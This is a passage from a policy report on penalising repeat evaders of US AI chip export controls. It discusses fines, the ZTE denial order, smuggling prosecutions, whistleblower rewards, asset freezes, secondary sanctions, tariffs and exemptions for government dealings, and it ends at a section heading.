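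A bill described in the Office of Rep. Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025) would do more, by raising the maximum penalty from twice to four times the transaction's value. The required chance of paying would halve, to 3.75 per cent at a 15 per cent margin and 12.5 per cent at a 50 per cent margin. A bill from Senators Kennedy and Kim, the U.S. Senate's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would also raise civil penalties, but neither bill would make any difference to a company with no money to pay them.

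### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, is the clearest case of a heavier penalty after a first one. Between 2010 and early 2016, it sent about $32 million worth of American goods to Iran without licences. It paused this trade in 2012, when Reuters exposed it, and secretly resumed in 2014 while the US government was still investigating. BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 and published internal ZTE documents that explained how to hide such sales behind other companies. BIS then issued a series of temporary licences that kept ZTE supplied while the two sides negotiated.

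In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, including obstruction of justice, and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion from BIS, the Justice Department and OFAC. BIS suspended $300 million of its share for seven years, and also suspended a seven-year denial order. ZTE had to accept an outside monitor, and BIS took the company off the Entity List. The $892 million that ZTE paid was about 28 times the value of the American goods, although the Iranian contracts that depended on those goods were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

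ZTE had also told the US government, in letters of November 2016 and July 2017, that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees involved in the scheme. It dismissed four senior employees, but in March 2018 it admitted that it had neither reprimanded the other 35 nor cut their bonuses. BIS treated the letters as false statements and activated the denial order on 15 April 2018, to run until March 2025. BIS did not accuse ZTE of resuming sales to Iran. ZTE called the order extremely unfair and said BIS had acted before the facts were established.

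ZTE's phones used Qualcomm chips and Google's Android software, and its network equipment needed American optical parts. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, the company, which had about 75,000 employees, announced that its main operations had stopped. The order also hurt its American suppliers. One of them, the optical-parts maker Acacia, had earned about 30 per cent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE.

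Four days later President Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade, wrote that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, because of "too many jobs in China lost". In June BIS agreed to replace the ban with new terms:

- ZTE would pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, to be lost if it offended again.
- It would replace its board and senior management within 30 days.
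- For ten years it would pay for compliance officials whom BIS chose and who answered to BIS.
- BIS would suspend a new denial order for ten years.

BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days. The Senate had voted to restore it through that year's defence bill, but the final version only restricted federal purchases of ZTE's equipment and federal contracts with companies that used it. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018 and was profitable again the next year.

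A federal judge later found that ZTE had twice violated its criminal probation, though neither ruling was about new sales to Iran. In October 2018 the judge ruled that the false statements had violated the probation, and extended it and the monitor's term by two years. In March 2022 the judge found another violation, connected with an alleged visa-fraud scheme that involved a former ZTE research director, but let the probation end without a further penalty.

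The ZTE case is good evidence that a ban can hurt a company that a fine cannot. ZTE survived the $892 million payment without trouble and still misled the government, whereas the denial order forced it to replace its leadership and accept ten years of inspection. But ZTE was already under a suspended ban when it sent the second letter, so the threat of a ban had not been enough to make it honest. Perhaps its managers did not expect BIS to carry out the threat over bonuses.

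The ZTE case is also evidence that the largest targets get rescued. Presidents get involved when a ban puts 75,000 jobs at risk, and other big companies will have noticed how quickly this ban ended. I don't think the reversal let ZTE off completely, though, because the company paid more in June 2018 than it had in 2017.

 

A long ban on a small AI chip broker would face little opposition in Washington, but the broker could evade it. A total ban on a large server maker would be harder to evade but would probably not last. A denial order can cover only some of a party's export privileges, so BIS could cut a manufacturer off from advanced AI chips while leaving its trade in ordinary parts alone. This would threaten fewer jobs than a total ban and might survive politically.

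### The fines of 2025 and 2026

Kessler told the House that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 its administrative penalties were already double the previous year's. A few large settlements account for most of these increases.

Cadence, an American company that makes chip design software, accounts for $95 million. It had sold its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was buying under an alias. In July 2025 Cadence also agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case, and it owed more than $140 million in total after the agencies credited each other's penalties.

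Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, settled for $252 million in February 2026. Peters called this the statutory maximum, which implies illegal sales of about $126 million. The buyer was SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, BIS told Applied by letter in September 2020 that it needed licences for certain sales to SMIC, and put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied worried that waiting for licences could put $1 billion a year in business at risk. It began building some machines partly in the United States and finishing them in South Korea, mistakenly believing that this made them foreign goods outside the US rules.

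Even the maximum fine looks modest compared with $1 billion a year. The export-control lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon that BIS seems to think big companies take little notice of small penalties, and noted that the settlement documents mention Applied's multi-billion-dollar revenue.

The other settlements were smaller. Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed to $36 million in penalties over microelectronics and car software that reached a company on the Entity List. Three companies paid around $1.5 million each over dealings with SMIC. One of them, Coastal PVA, sold brushes used in chipmaking and had no export compliance policy.

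All these companies had assets, a fixed address and a reason to settle. Several had misunderstood the rules, and none was a front company. The record totals show that BIS now fines established businesses much more heavily, which may well make those businesses more careful, but the totals are poor evidence that smugglers have become more afraid.

### Prosecutions over AI servers

The government relies mainly on criminal charges against smugglers. The largest case so far, over the replica servers, is against three men linked to Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they arranged the illegal purchase of $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using orders from South-East Asian companies to hide Chinese buyers. A logistics company allegedly repackaged the machines in Taiwan, according to Engadget's *Three people have been charged with illegally exporting NVIDIA GPUs to China*. The Justice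 Department says the men acted to increase sales. The Washington Times (2026) reported that when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in March 2026, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a fugitive and the other two men were due in court.

Super Micro is not a defendant, and according to the indictment its compliance staff were deceived. BIS could in principle still seek a civil fine. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 to exporting computers to Iran and paid a $150,000 criminal fine. OFAC's five-year limit would exclude that case. BIS has no such limit, but it would be harsh to call a company a repeat evader because of a two-decade-old offence and a scheme that its employees allegedly hid from it.

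A second indictment followed within two weeks. Prosecutors accuse two Americans and a Chinese national of conspiring in 2023 to send servers to China through Thailand. One of them, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained a controlled chip. Nvidia argues in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the case shows its checks work, because the men never received chips from the company.

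On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Lui allegedly told manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 that their servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the machines on to China.

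The evidence in the indictment includes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies in 2024. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment, and the charges remain allegations.

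If the allegations are true, the maximum civil fine would exceed $600 million, which a company like Earthmade could hardly pay. Prison is the more serious threat, with a maximum of 50 years according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. US authorities could reach Lui because he lived in California, but they can't reach his alleged buyers, who can look for another supplier.

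### Paying people to report evasion

Raising p is usually harder than raising the fine, because the people who know about a diversion have a strong incentive to keep quiet. Even the huge Huawei order at TSMC was discovered by chance. Lawfare recounts that the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found that TSMC seemed to have made it. TSMC then reported the violation, but the chips had already gone to China.

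The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay for such information. Anyone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, or $25 million to $76 million on a fine the size of Applied's. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because a warehouse worker in Malaysia may know more than anyone in the United States. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

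The bill excludes people on the Entity List and, in most cases, those who learned of the violation through compliance or audit work. Compliance staff could still qualify if, for example, they had reported the problem internally and waited 120 days. Employers could not punish whistleblowers, and an employee who lost their job could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Those lawsuits would be in American courts, so they would protect the warehouse worker less.

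CNAS supports rewarding whistleblowers and cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid them over $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS infers that their tips contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. Some of those cases might have succeeded without the tips, so the figures do not measure how much the rewards increased detection.

Rewards would probably work best against large companies, where many employees know about each sale and the government can collect the fine. They would do less against shell companies, because the reward is a share of the fine and a shell company may have no money to pay it. The bill also describes a programme to reward information that leads to fines or forfeitures, but its award clause mentions only fines. Someone who exposed a smuggler might therefore get little or nothing if the government took the proceeds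 through forfeiture. Congress could fix this by basing the award on everything the government recovers.

Handling more tips would also require more investigators. Kessler says his staff already have more cases and leads than they can handle, so without the larger budget, a reward programme might mainly add to the backlog.

The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), and a House committee had approved a companion bill in April. The bill is not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported in December as cleared for the defence package, so it may need a separate vote in the House. Until it passes, people who know about smuggling must rely on more general programmes, such as the Justice Department's pilot scheme for corporate whistleblowers, which National Law Review's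 *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists among the current options.

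## Blocking sanctions and secondary sanctions

Fines and trading bans do little to an evader who keeps no money in the United States and buys through companies with other names. But the evader still has to pay for the chips, and large international payments usually need a bank with access to dollars. An asset freeze cuts off those payments. Secondary sanctions also threaten the banks, shippers and customers that help the evader.

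### What a freeze adds to a trade listing

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 authorizes most American asset freezes. The president declares a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, then issues an executive order defining the conduct that will lead to a freeze, and OFAC chooses whom to name. A typical notice, in the Federal Register (2026), blocks "all property and interests in property subject to U.S. jurisdiction" and generally forbids US persons to deal with those it names. The owners keep legal title, but they can't sell, spend or move the property without OFAC's permission.

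An Entity List entry restricts only what a company can receive under US export rules. An American firm may still buy from that company, lend to it, insure its cargo or rent it an office. Blocking sanctions forbid all of these, so they can hurt a company that already owns the chips it needs. For example, a data-centre operator in Singapore that already has its servers loses little from an Entity List entry until they need replacing, but blocking sanctions could stop its customers from paying in dollars and its lenders from renewing their loans.

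OFAC also has a 50 per cent rule, which BIS borrowed for its suspended Affiliates Rule. Unlike the BIS rule, OFAC's is in force and applies to companies inside the United States. If OFAC froze Inspur Group's property, the freeze would automatically cover Aivres in California as long as Inspur owned at least half of it.

The important step against the family behind Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three imaginary resellers, would be to freeze the family members' own assets. Because they own 80 per cent of each company, the freeze would also cover all three, along with any new company in which they held at least half, from the day they formed it. If they reduced their stake in a company to less than half, OFAC would have to show that they still controlled it and name it separately. The outside investor would own a fifth of a business that American banks could not deal with, and would have been much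 better off under an Entity List entry.

Foreign banks enforce these freezes because of how dollar payments work. Suppose a reseller in Malaysia owes a supplier in Taiwan $7 million. The reseller's bank holds an account at a bank in New York, known as a correspondent account. The dollars move between accounts in the United States, and the New York bank must freeze the payment if it recognises a blocked party. Hiding the party's name from that bank is also an offence. According to a sanctions notice circulated by CUS, a Cypriot shipowners' association, foreigners may not cause US persons to violate sanctions, even unwittingly.

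Even a bank with no American branch will usually comply with US sanctions, because otherwise it could lose the ability to pay, borrow or lend in dollars (Ayres and Tsering, 2025, *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion*). The sanctions can still fail when banks don't recognize who is paying, as when Li Fangwei paid through companies they did not know.

### What a drafter has to decide

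A freeze on its own needs some American link, such as a US person or a dollar payment, but secondary sanctions can apply without one. If a Chinese bank moves yuan from a Chinese buyer to a Malaysian broker, it has probably broken no American law, but the United States can still threaten to close the bank's dollar accounts if it keeps serving the broker.

Policymakers first need to decide what conduct triggers the penalty. Banks can easily check a list of names by computer, but a list of goods is much harder to check because a bank may see only an invoice for "computer equipment" and cannot tell a controlled server from an ordinary one.

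The drafter then has to decide how much the bank must have known. The Iran sanctions that Congress passed in 2010 covered foreign banks that acted "knowingly", which included those that should have known. The December 2023 order on Russia covers banks that acted "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). A bank cannot avoid sanctions under that order by asking no questions, but it also cannot be sure that careful checks will protect it, so the safest course may be to drop every customer who looks risky.

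Most secondary sanctions apply only to "significant" transactions, a term with no fixed dollar threshold. OFAC weighs the size, number and frequency of the transactions, whether managers knew about them, whether they form a pattern and whether anyone tried to hide them. An evader therefore can't escape sanctions just by splitting one large payment into many smaller ones. This flexibility matters less for AI servers, since even a small order costs millions of dollars.

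Different helpers see different parts of a smuggling deal, so the trigger for sanctions should depend on which helper faces them. The following is one way to match triggers to helpers for AI chips.

| Third party | What it can usually see | A trigger it could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Names, amounts and some invoices | Moving money for a named evader |
| Freight company | The recipient, the route and any repackaging | Carrying or relabelling servers for a named evader |
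| Chip buyer | The seller, the price and the serial numbers | Buying machines that BIS has publicly identified as diverted |
| Cloud customer | The operator's name, but rarely where its chips came from | Starting a new contract with a named operator |

Secondary sanctions can work on specialised contractors as well as banks. In December 2019 Congress threatened to sanction companies that supplied ships to lay Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025) reports that Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, left the project almost immediately. Russia still finished the pipeline, but much later.

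Penalties range from a private warning to a full freeze. In between, the Treasury can put conditions on a foreign bank's correspondent accounts or order American banks to close them. A 2017 law, the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, lists twelve penalties, including bans on large American loans and on export licences, and requires the president to impose at least five on anyone who does significant business with Russia's arms industry. Lesser penalties matter because a threat to freeze a very large bank is hard to believe when the freeze would hurt thousands of businesses that had nothing to do with the offence.

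Regulators have to prepare even for the closing of a penalised bank's accounts. K2 Integrity reported that when the 2023 order came out, OFAC also issued a general licence so that American banks could, without breaching the ban, close the correspondent accounts of any foreign bank it might penalise later.

### The December 2023 order on foreign banks

Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, let the Treasury penalise foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could restrict the banks' American accounts or, according to Orrick's *US Authorizes Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions That Support Russia Industrial Base* (2024), freeze their assets. At first the list of customers to avoid had about 1,200 names, according to the finance blogger Koning (2024). Foreign banks could still serve other Russians,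 including some under ordinary US sanctions.

In June 2024 the US Treasury extended the threat of secondary sanctions to dealings with all sanctioned Russian entities. GTR's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* notes that these included Sberbank and VTB, two of Russia's largest lenders. Foreign banks now had to consider the Russian bank on the other end of a payment as well as the customer.

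The order affected payments first. By February 2024, seven people familiar with the trade had told reporters that it was slowing or disrupting payments between Turkey and Russia, including some for oil, which the order did not target (Cyprus Mail, 2024). In June the Russian arm of the Bank of China stopped dealing with sanctioned Russian lenders, according to The Moscow Times (2024). By the middle of the year Chinese banks were sending back about 80 per cent of Russian payments in yuan, according to Russian state-controlled media cited by The Kyiv Independent. The figure may be only a rough estimate, but it is notable that a state-controlled outlet reported it.

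The trade figures changed much less than one would expect from the payment reports. Most of the figures below come from *Russia’s weak spot* (Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński, September 2024), a study from a Warsaw research centre. The others come from bne IntelliNews' *Smarter US sanctions seen driving down Turkey-Russia trade* (2024) and *While China’s car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (2025), a bulletin from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland institute.

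| Trade in all goods | Period | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish exports to Russia | January–March 2024 | Down 33.7% |
| Turkish exports to Russia | January–July 2024 | Down about 20% |
| Chinese exports to Russia | March and April 2024 | Down by more than 10% |
| Chinese exports to Russia | August 2024 | Up 10% |
| All Russian imports | January–August 2024 | Down about 8%, to $187 billion |
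| Chinese exports to Russia | January–June 2025 | Down 9%, but up 4% without vehicles |

The fall in Chinese exports lasted about two months. Turkey's was larger and lasted longer, though the seven-month figure implies that it eased after March. The decline in 2025 followed a sharp increase in Russia's fees on imported cars, and banks played little part in it.

These figures cover everything from excavators to clothes, so they are a poor measure of the effect of an order aimed at military supplies. A better measure is the trade in 50 types of goods that the United States and its allies consider most useful to Russia's war effort. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows these goods month by month. In 2023 India usually sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of one class of these goods, mostly electronic parts, navigation equipment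 and digital cameras. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the deputy Treasury secretary reportedly wrote to India's banking association with a thinly veiled threat. Sales rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

A 95 per cent drop in one month is the most striking result in this literature. Advance payment for August's shipments would explain the delay after the letter, and no other American measure in those weeks fits the timing as well. But the evidence covers only one country and one class of goods, and the summer peak may have been a few large contracts that were ending anyway. Risinger and colleagues think Indian and Russian efforts to balance their trade also played a small part.

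Russian buyers and their suppliers found other routes. BOFIT (2024) reported in May that small Chinese banks with no other international business had taken a larger share of the payments. These banks had no dollar business to lose, but Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński doubt that they could handle the volume. Russian importers also opened companies and bank accounts in third countries, or paid in cash, cryptocurrency and gold. Exports to Russia from Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan grew while those from Turkey, Kazakhstan and Armenia fell. Large Russian companies had lawyers and accountants who could set up new channels, so small and medium-sized firms suffered most.

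Many suppliers kept selling but charged more. Between 2021 and 2024, the average price of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere, according to a Bank of Finland study described in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). A Russian factory with a fixed budget could therefore buy about 42 per cent less than if its prices had also risen by 9 per cent (1 − 1.09/1.87). Turkish exporters raised their prices to Russia by 25 to 55 per cent more on sanctioned goods than on other exports (Fortune, 2025).

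Higher prices also mean that import values understate the effect, because an 8 per cent fall in spending then reflects a larger fall in the quantity of goods. But the price data start two years before the bank order and reflect every sanction since the invasion. Average prices may also have risen because Russia bought better versions of the same products.

Other measures in 2024 may also have reduced Turkey's exports to Russia. On the day the Treasury widened the order in June, the United States also froze the assets of more than 300 people and companies connected with Russia's war, according to K2 Integrity. They included the Moscow Exchange, where much of Russia's yuan trading took place. OFAC was also blacklisting more middlemen in third countries. The European Union's exports to Russia fell by about 20 per cent in the first seven months of the year, as much as Turkey's, although the order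 was aimed mainly at banks outside the sanctioning countries. The comparison is rough because the EU's own sanctions could explain its decline, but it is a reason not to credit the bank order with all of Turkey's decline.

Researchers disagree about how much the order achieved. Hilgenstock ranks it among the most effective measures taken against Russia, and says that the threat alone was enough for almost two years. The second claim is slightly too strong, since the Treasury sanctioned a Kyrgyz bank, Keremet, in January 2025 for helping Russia evade sanctions. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that sensitive trade through third countries declined, but that the timing only loosely matches particular secondary sanctions and that a new route usually replaced each one that closed.

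CSIS finds that Russia's total imports of sensitive goods had largely recovered within a year of the invasion, while Risinger and his co-authors find that imports of the 50 types of goods they studied stayed down by more than half for a long time. The second estimate relies on data from exporting countries, and some of the most important, such as the United Arab Emirates, report none, so the real fall was probably smaller than it suggests.

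There is strong evidence that the order disrupted payments, and the Indian case makes it likely that a direct warning to banks can quickly stop a particular trade. There is much weaker evidence that the order reduced Russia's total supply for more than a few months.

### Using the same threat over AI chips

OFAC does not appear to have sanctioned anyone for diverting AI chips as of 5 December 2026. The known cases, including November's listing of Megaspeed, have come from BIS and the Justice Department. The notice that listed Megaspeed also named a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*).

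OFAC does sanction people who buy technology for other governments. In August 2026 it sanctioned a Hong Kong company, Sweet Ocean, and its network for allegedly obtaining laser equipment for an Iranian defence university, according to Bloomberg's *Dozens of Chinese, Hong Kong firms hit by Trump admin's Iran sanctions*. In June it used Executive Order 13382, the 2005 order on weapons of mass destruction, against Chinese and Hong Kong suppliers of the Iranian military (U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran’s Military and Weapons Programs*). Those powers depend on a link to Iran or to such weapons. A broker who smuggles servers to a Chinese internet company has neither link, so the president would probably need to issue a new order, or Congress to pass a law, making repeated chip diversion a ground for freezing assets.

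Such a freeze could have helped in the Earthmade case. If in early 2024 OFAC had frozen the property of the two Malaysian companies that allegedly paid Earthmade, the first American bank to recognise their names should have stopped their dollar payments. The owners could have formed new companies, but they would have had to open new bank accounts and persuade a bank that a company with no history had a good reason to send tens of millions of dollars to a small computer dealer.

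The threat of secondary sanctions would probably work best on banks in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the Emirates. These banks need dollars, and they can easily give up a customer as small as a chip broker. Indian banks were in a similar position in 2024. The threat would probably work less well on the big Chinese banks. They could turn Russian customers away without losing much business, because Russia buys only about 3 per cent of China's goods exports. They could hardly do the same to Alibaba or Tencent, which are among China's largest companies, and Beijing would be unlikely to let them.

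The American government has also been reluctant to sanction major Chinese banks. Its August 2026 sanctions over Iran hit small Chinese and Hong Kong firms but spared those banks, even though the United States had been at war with Iran. A threat to cut them off over AI chips would therefore be hard to believe.

The Russian price data suggest a drawback to using sanctions against chip smuggling. If sanctions raise the price of smuggled servers, Chinese developers can afford fewer of them, as intended, but the brokers still willing to sell may earn more on each one. A broker with a bigger margin can tolerate a greater risk of being fined. Extra middlemen and bank fees would absorb some of the price increase, so margins might not rise that much. Even so, the government should expect the brokers who remain to be harder to deter than those who leave, and should spend more on catching them.

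The effect of sanctions also depends on the type of company. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of supply chains in neutral countries, finds that multinationals there cut their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia while local firms increased theirs. In the chip trade, the threat of sanctions might quickly persuade an international freight company to refuse suspicious shipments of servers, but the business might then go to a local haulier with no customers in the United States.

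### The warning about Huawei's chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning companies everywhere that using certain advanced Chinese AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, could break American law. The guidance was close to a secondary sanction, but it did not use the financial system.

The argument has three steps. First, advanced chips designed by Chinese companies were probably developed or made with American software or equipment, which brings them under US export rules. Second, Huawei and others probably had no licence for this, so making the chips was itself a violation. Third, General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of those rules, forbids anyone who knows of a violation to buy, use, store, finance, transport or service the item. By publishing its suspicion, BIS gave the whole industry the knowledge that the prohibition requires. The law firm Freshfields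 compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter sent to everyone at once.

A data centre in Kuala Lumpur that has never bought anything from an American company could face American penalties for running a Huawei server. China called the American restrictions discriminatory and warned that anyone who helped to carry them out might face consequences under Chinese law, so the data centre could also get into trouble with China for refusing the chips.

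The guidance is aimed at buyers of Chinese chips, so it does not directly concern people who smuggle American ones. It also rests on a factual presumption. A buyer cannot inspect a chip to learn what software its designers used, and Huawei is unlikely to disclose it.

The same prohibition would be fairer, and probably more effective, if BIS used it against smuggled Nvidia servers. The violation would be easier to prove, because it depends on whether the exporter had a licence for that shipment. BIS could publish the serial numbers of diverted machines, so that anyone who later bought, hosted, repaired or financed one would be on notice, whatever name the seller used. Smugglers can fake the stickers on a server, as the Super Micro indictment alleges, so this would work better with identifiers stored in the chips. Publishing the numbers would do little inside China, where BIS cannot inspect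 anything, but much of the resale trade passes through countries where it can.

### Secondary tariffs

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", or sell China what American companies no longer may. If allies backfilled anyway, the plan recommended using the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs" against them. A secondary tariff is a tax on imports from a country because of its dealings with a third party.

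Secondary tariffs have mainly been tried over oil. In August 2025 President Trump put an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian crude. Hilgenstock estimates that the tariff could cost India more than $22 billion a year, whereas Indian companies had saved at least $17 billion in total from cheap Russian oil since early 2022. India did not cut its purchases in the first months, although on those figures it would have been better off stopping. Trump had earlier threatened tariffs on imports from any country that bought Venezuelan oil, but he had imposed none by the middle of 2025, according to CEPA, a think tank.

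A tariff on a whole country is a poorly targeted sanction on repeat evaders. Indian refiners bought the oil, but exporters of clothes and machinery and their American customers bore the tariff. Similarly, a tariff on Malaysia over chips would fall on its furniture makers and might not affect a broker who had moved a few hundred servers through Port Klang. It could push the Malaysian government to inspect more cargo, and a tariff might make more sense against the Netherlands or Japan, where the government decides whether chipmaking machines may be exported.

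The legal basis for secondary tariffs has also weakened. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 emergency-powers act does not authorise tariffs. A president who wanted secondary tariffs over chips would now need another statute, and most of the alternatives require an investigation first or limit how long the tariff can last. The ruling does not affect asset freezes.

### Reach, and what it costs

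The usual argument for secondary sanctions is that they reach companies that buy no American goods. That matters less for AI chips than it did for missile parts, because export controls already cover Nvidia's servers worldwide. Secondary sanctions still add pressure on businesses that deal with the smuggler, such as the bank that moves the money and the warehouse that changes the labels.

Sanctions on oil tankers allow a comparison of listings with and without a secondary threat. By October 2025 the EU had listed 526 tankers that carried Russian oil, Britain 519 and the United States 215, and only 152 ships were on all three lists. American listings had the stronger effect, according to Hilgenstock, because ports and refineries that dealt with those ships risked American penalties. The comparison is imperfect because the United States may have picked ships that were easier to put out of business.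 Hilgenstock adds that buyers could still get Russian oil on unlisted tankers, so they gave up little by complying. A chip buyer would have the same reason to avoid a sanctioned broker only if it could get enough servers lawfully from someone else, which a Chinese company might not be able to do.

Derek Scissors, who studies Chinese investment at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bloomberg that sanctions on individual companies are "meaningless" because new companies appear faster than the government can name them. He said the August 2026 targets "exist in a universe of tens of thousands". He is largely right about shell companies, and his point is also the best argument for putting pressure on banks. Banks take years to establish and need a licence, so an evader who loses one cannot simply register another.

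American allies object to secondary sanctions in principle. The EU regards them as a breach of international law, and since 1996 it has had a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions and lets them sue for the damage those sanctions cause. The statute made little difference when the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. European companies gave up their Iranian business because they could not risk losing access to dollars. European governments then set up INSTEX, a payment channel for trade with Iran, which completed its first transaction in March 2020, handled only a few more and closed in 2023.

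The EU's blocking statute covers American measures on Cuba and Iran, so it would not apply to a chip sanction unless the EU amended it. The EU has also moved some way towards the American position. Since 2023 it has restricted exports to companies in third countries that help Russia evade EU controls, and since July 2025 it has been able to ban dealings with foreign banks that do the same. Companies obey American secondary sanctions, but to enforce chip controls the United States also needs customs officers in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan to open crates and share records. Their governments may be less willing to help if Washington has just threatened their banks.

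The harm to lawful trade is better documented. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, used Russian customs records to study goods that a sanctioning country never banned but might have, because another country had already banned the same product. They compared each product from each country with other trade before and after new sanctions, allowing for monthly changes that affected a whole country or product, and found that imports of these goods fell too. They estimate that the sanctions added after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion by the end of 2023, and that two-thirds of this loss was in goods that were only at risk of a ban.

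Their data end in the month Biden signed the bank order, so they do not show its effect, and most of the exporters they studied were in countries that had sanctions of their own. The finding is still relevant because it shows how far companies pull back when they do not know where the limit is. Many governments would welcome that caution in response to the war against Ukraine, but for AI chips it would mostly do harm. American policy is to sell chips to lawful customers in South-East Asia, and a bank in Kuala Lumpur that refused every payment for a server would hurt Nvidia, hospitals and universities along with the smugglers. A published list of names would limit this damage, as would a written promise not to penalise a bank that had made specified checks and found nothing.

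Critics also argue that each new threat gives other countries a reason to stop using the dollar. By the middle of 2024, Russia was paying for about 43 per cent of its imports in roubles and around 40 per cent in yuan. China's cross-border payment system now handles over $100 billion a day, according to CSIS. But the Atlantic Council notes that China still relies on dollar markets and so remains vulnerable "for now". Alternatives are also hard to build, as INSTEX showed despite the support of three large European governments.

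Threatening China's largest banks could change which currencies the world uses, but sanctions on chip brokers alone would hardly do so, because the sums are too small and the brokers have few allies. OFAC can avoid most of this risk when it sanctions repeat evaders if it first freezes the property of the people who control the network, then privately warns the banks in transit countries that handle their money, and closes the dollar accounts only of banks that continue to handle it.

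## Exceptions and waivers for government activity

A freeze on an evader's property can also stop the government that imposed it from dealing with the evader. Police may need to pay an informant in the evader's network, and a military agency may depend on equipment that only the evader can service. Sanctions laws therefore exempt some official dealings, and the drafter has to write these exemptions without letting an important supplier escape punishment.

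### Why a government exempts its own dealings

Suppose OFAC has frozen the property of Cedar, the imaginary reseller in Singapore. A federal agent posing as a buyer wants to send Cedar a $50,000 deposit to find out who delivers its servers. Without an exemption, the payment could be unlawful. Even with one, the agent's bank would see only a blocked name, so the agency would have to brief the bank privately or find another way to pay. The agency would face the same problem with each monthly payment to an informant whose own property is frozen.

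Military procurement is different because the government wants the goods themselves. If a sanctioned company is the only one that can repair a radar, a strict ban could ground aircraft while the company looks for other customers. An exemption for such contracts protects the armed forces but lets the company keep receiving government money.

Treaty duties mostly concern travel. Under a 1947 agreement with the United Nations, the United States has to let foreign officials reach the UN headquarters in New York, so sanctions that include a travel ban usually exempt these officials. Humanitarian exemptions mainly serve private traders and aid groups. They can matter in chip smuggling cases because a large technology company may also distribute medicines to patients who had no part in the smuggling.

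A law can make room for such dealings in several ways.

| Tool | What it does | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Puts a class of dealings outside the sanction from the start | Congress writes it, and the agency using it usually judges whether it applies | Often nobody |
| Waiver | Lifts the sanction for a particular party or case | The president, or an official acting for the president | Usually Congress |
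| Licence | Permits particular dealings while the sanction stays in force | OFAC for frozen property, BIS for exports | The applicant, or the public if the licence is open to everyone |
| Sunset | Ends a measure, or an exemption from it, on a set date | Congress, or the agency that wrote the measure | Everyone, in advance |

Undercover work needs an exception, because applying for permission to make each payment would create more records and let more people know about the operation. The drawback is that there may be no outside check on how the agency uses the exception. A licence can be much narrower. For example, OFAC could allow a hospital to pay Cedar's last $30,000 invoice and nothing else.

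Under a sunset, a measure ends unless officials who want to keep it persuade Congress again, so those who want it to end can simply wait. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, House members agreed to sunset every pilot programme in their 2027 defence bill within two years.

### The clauses in two 2026 bills

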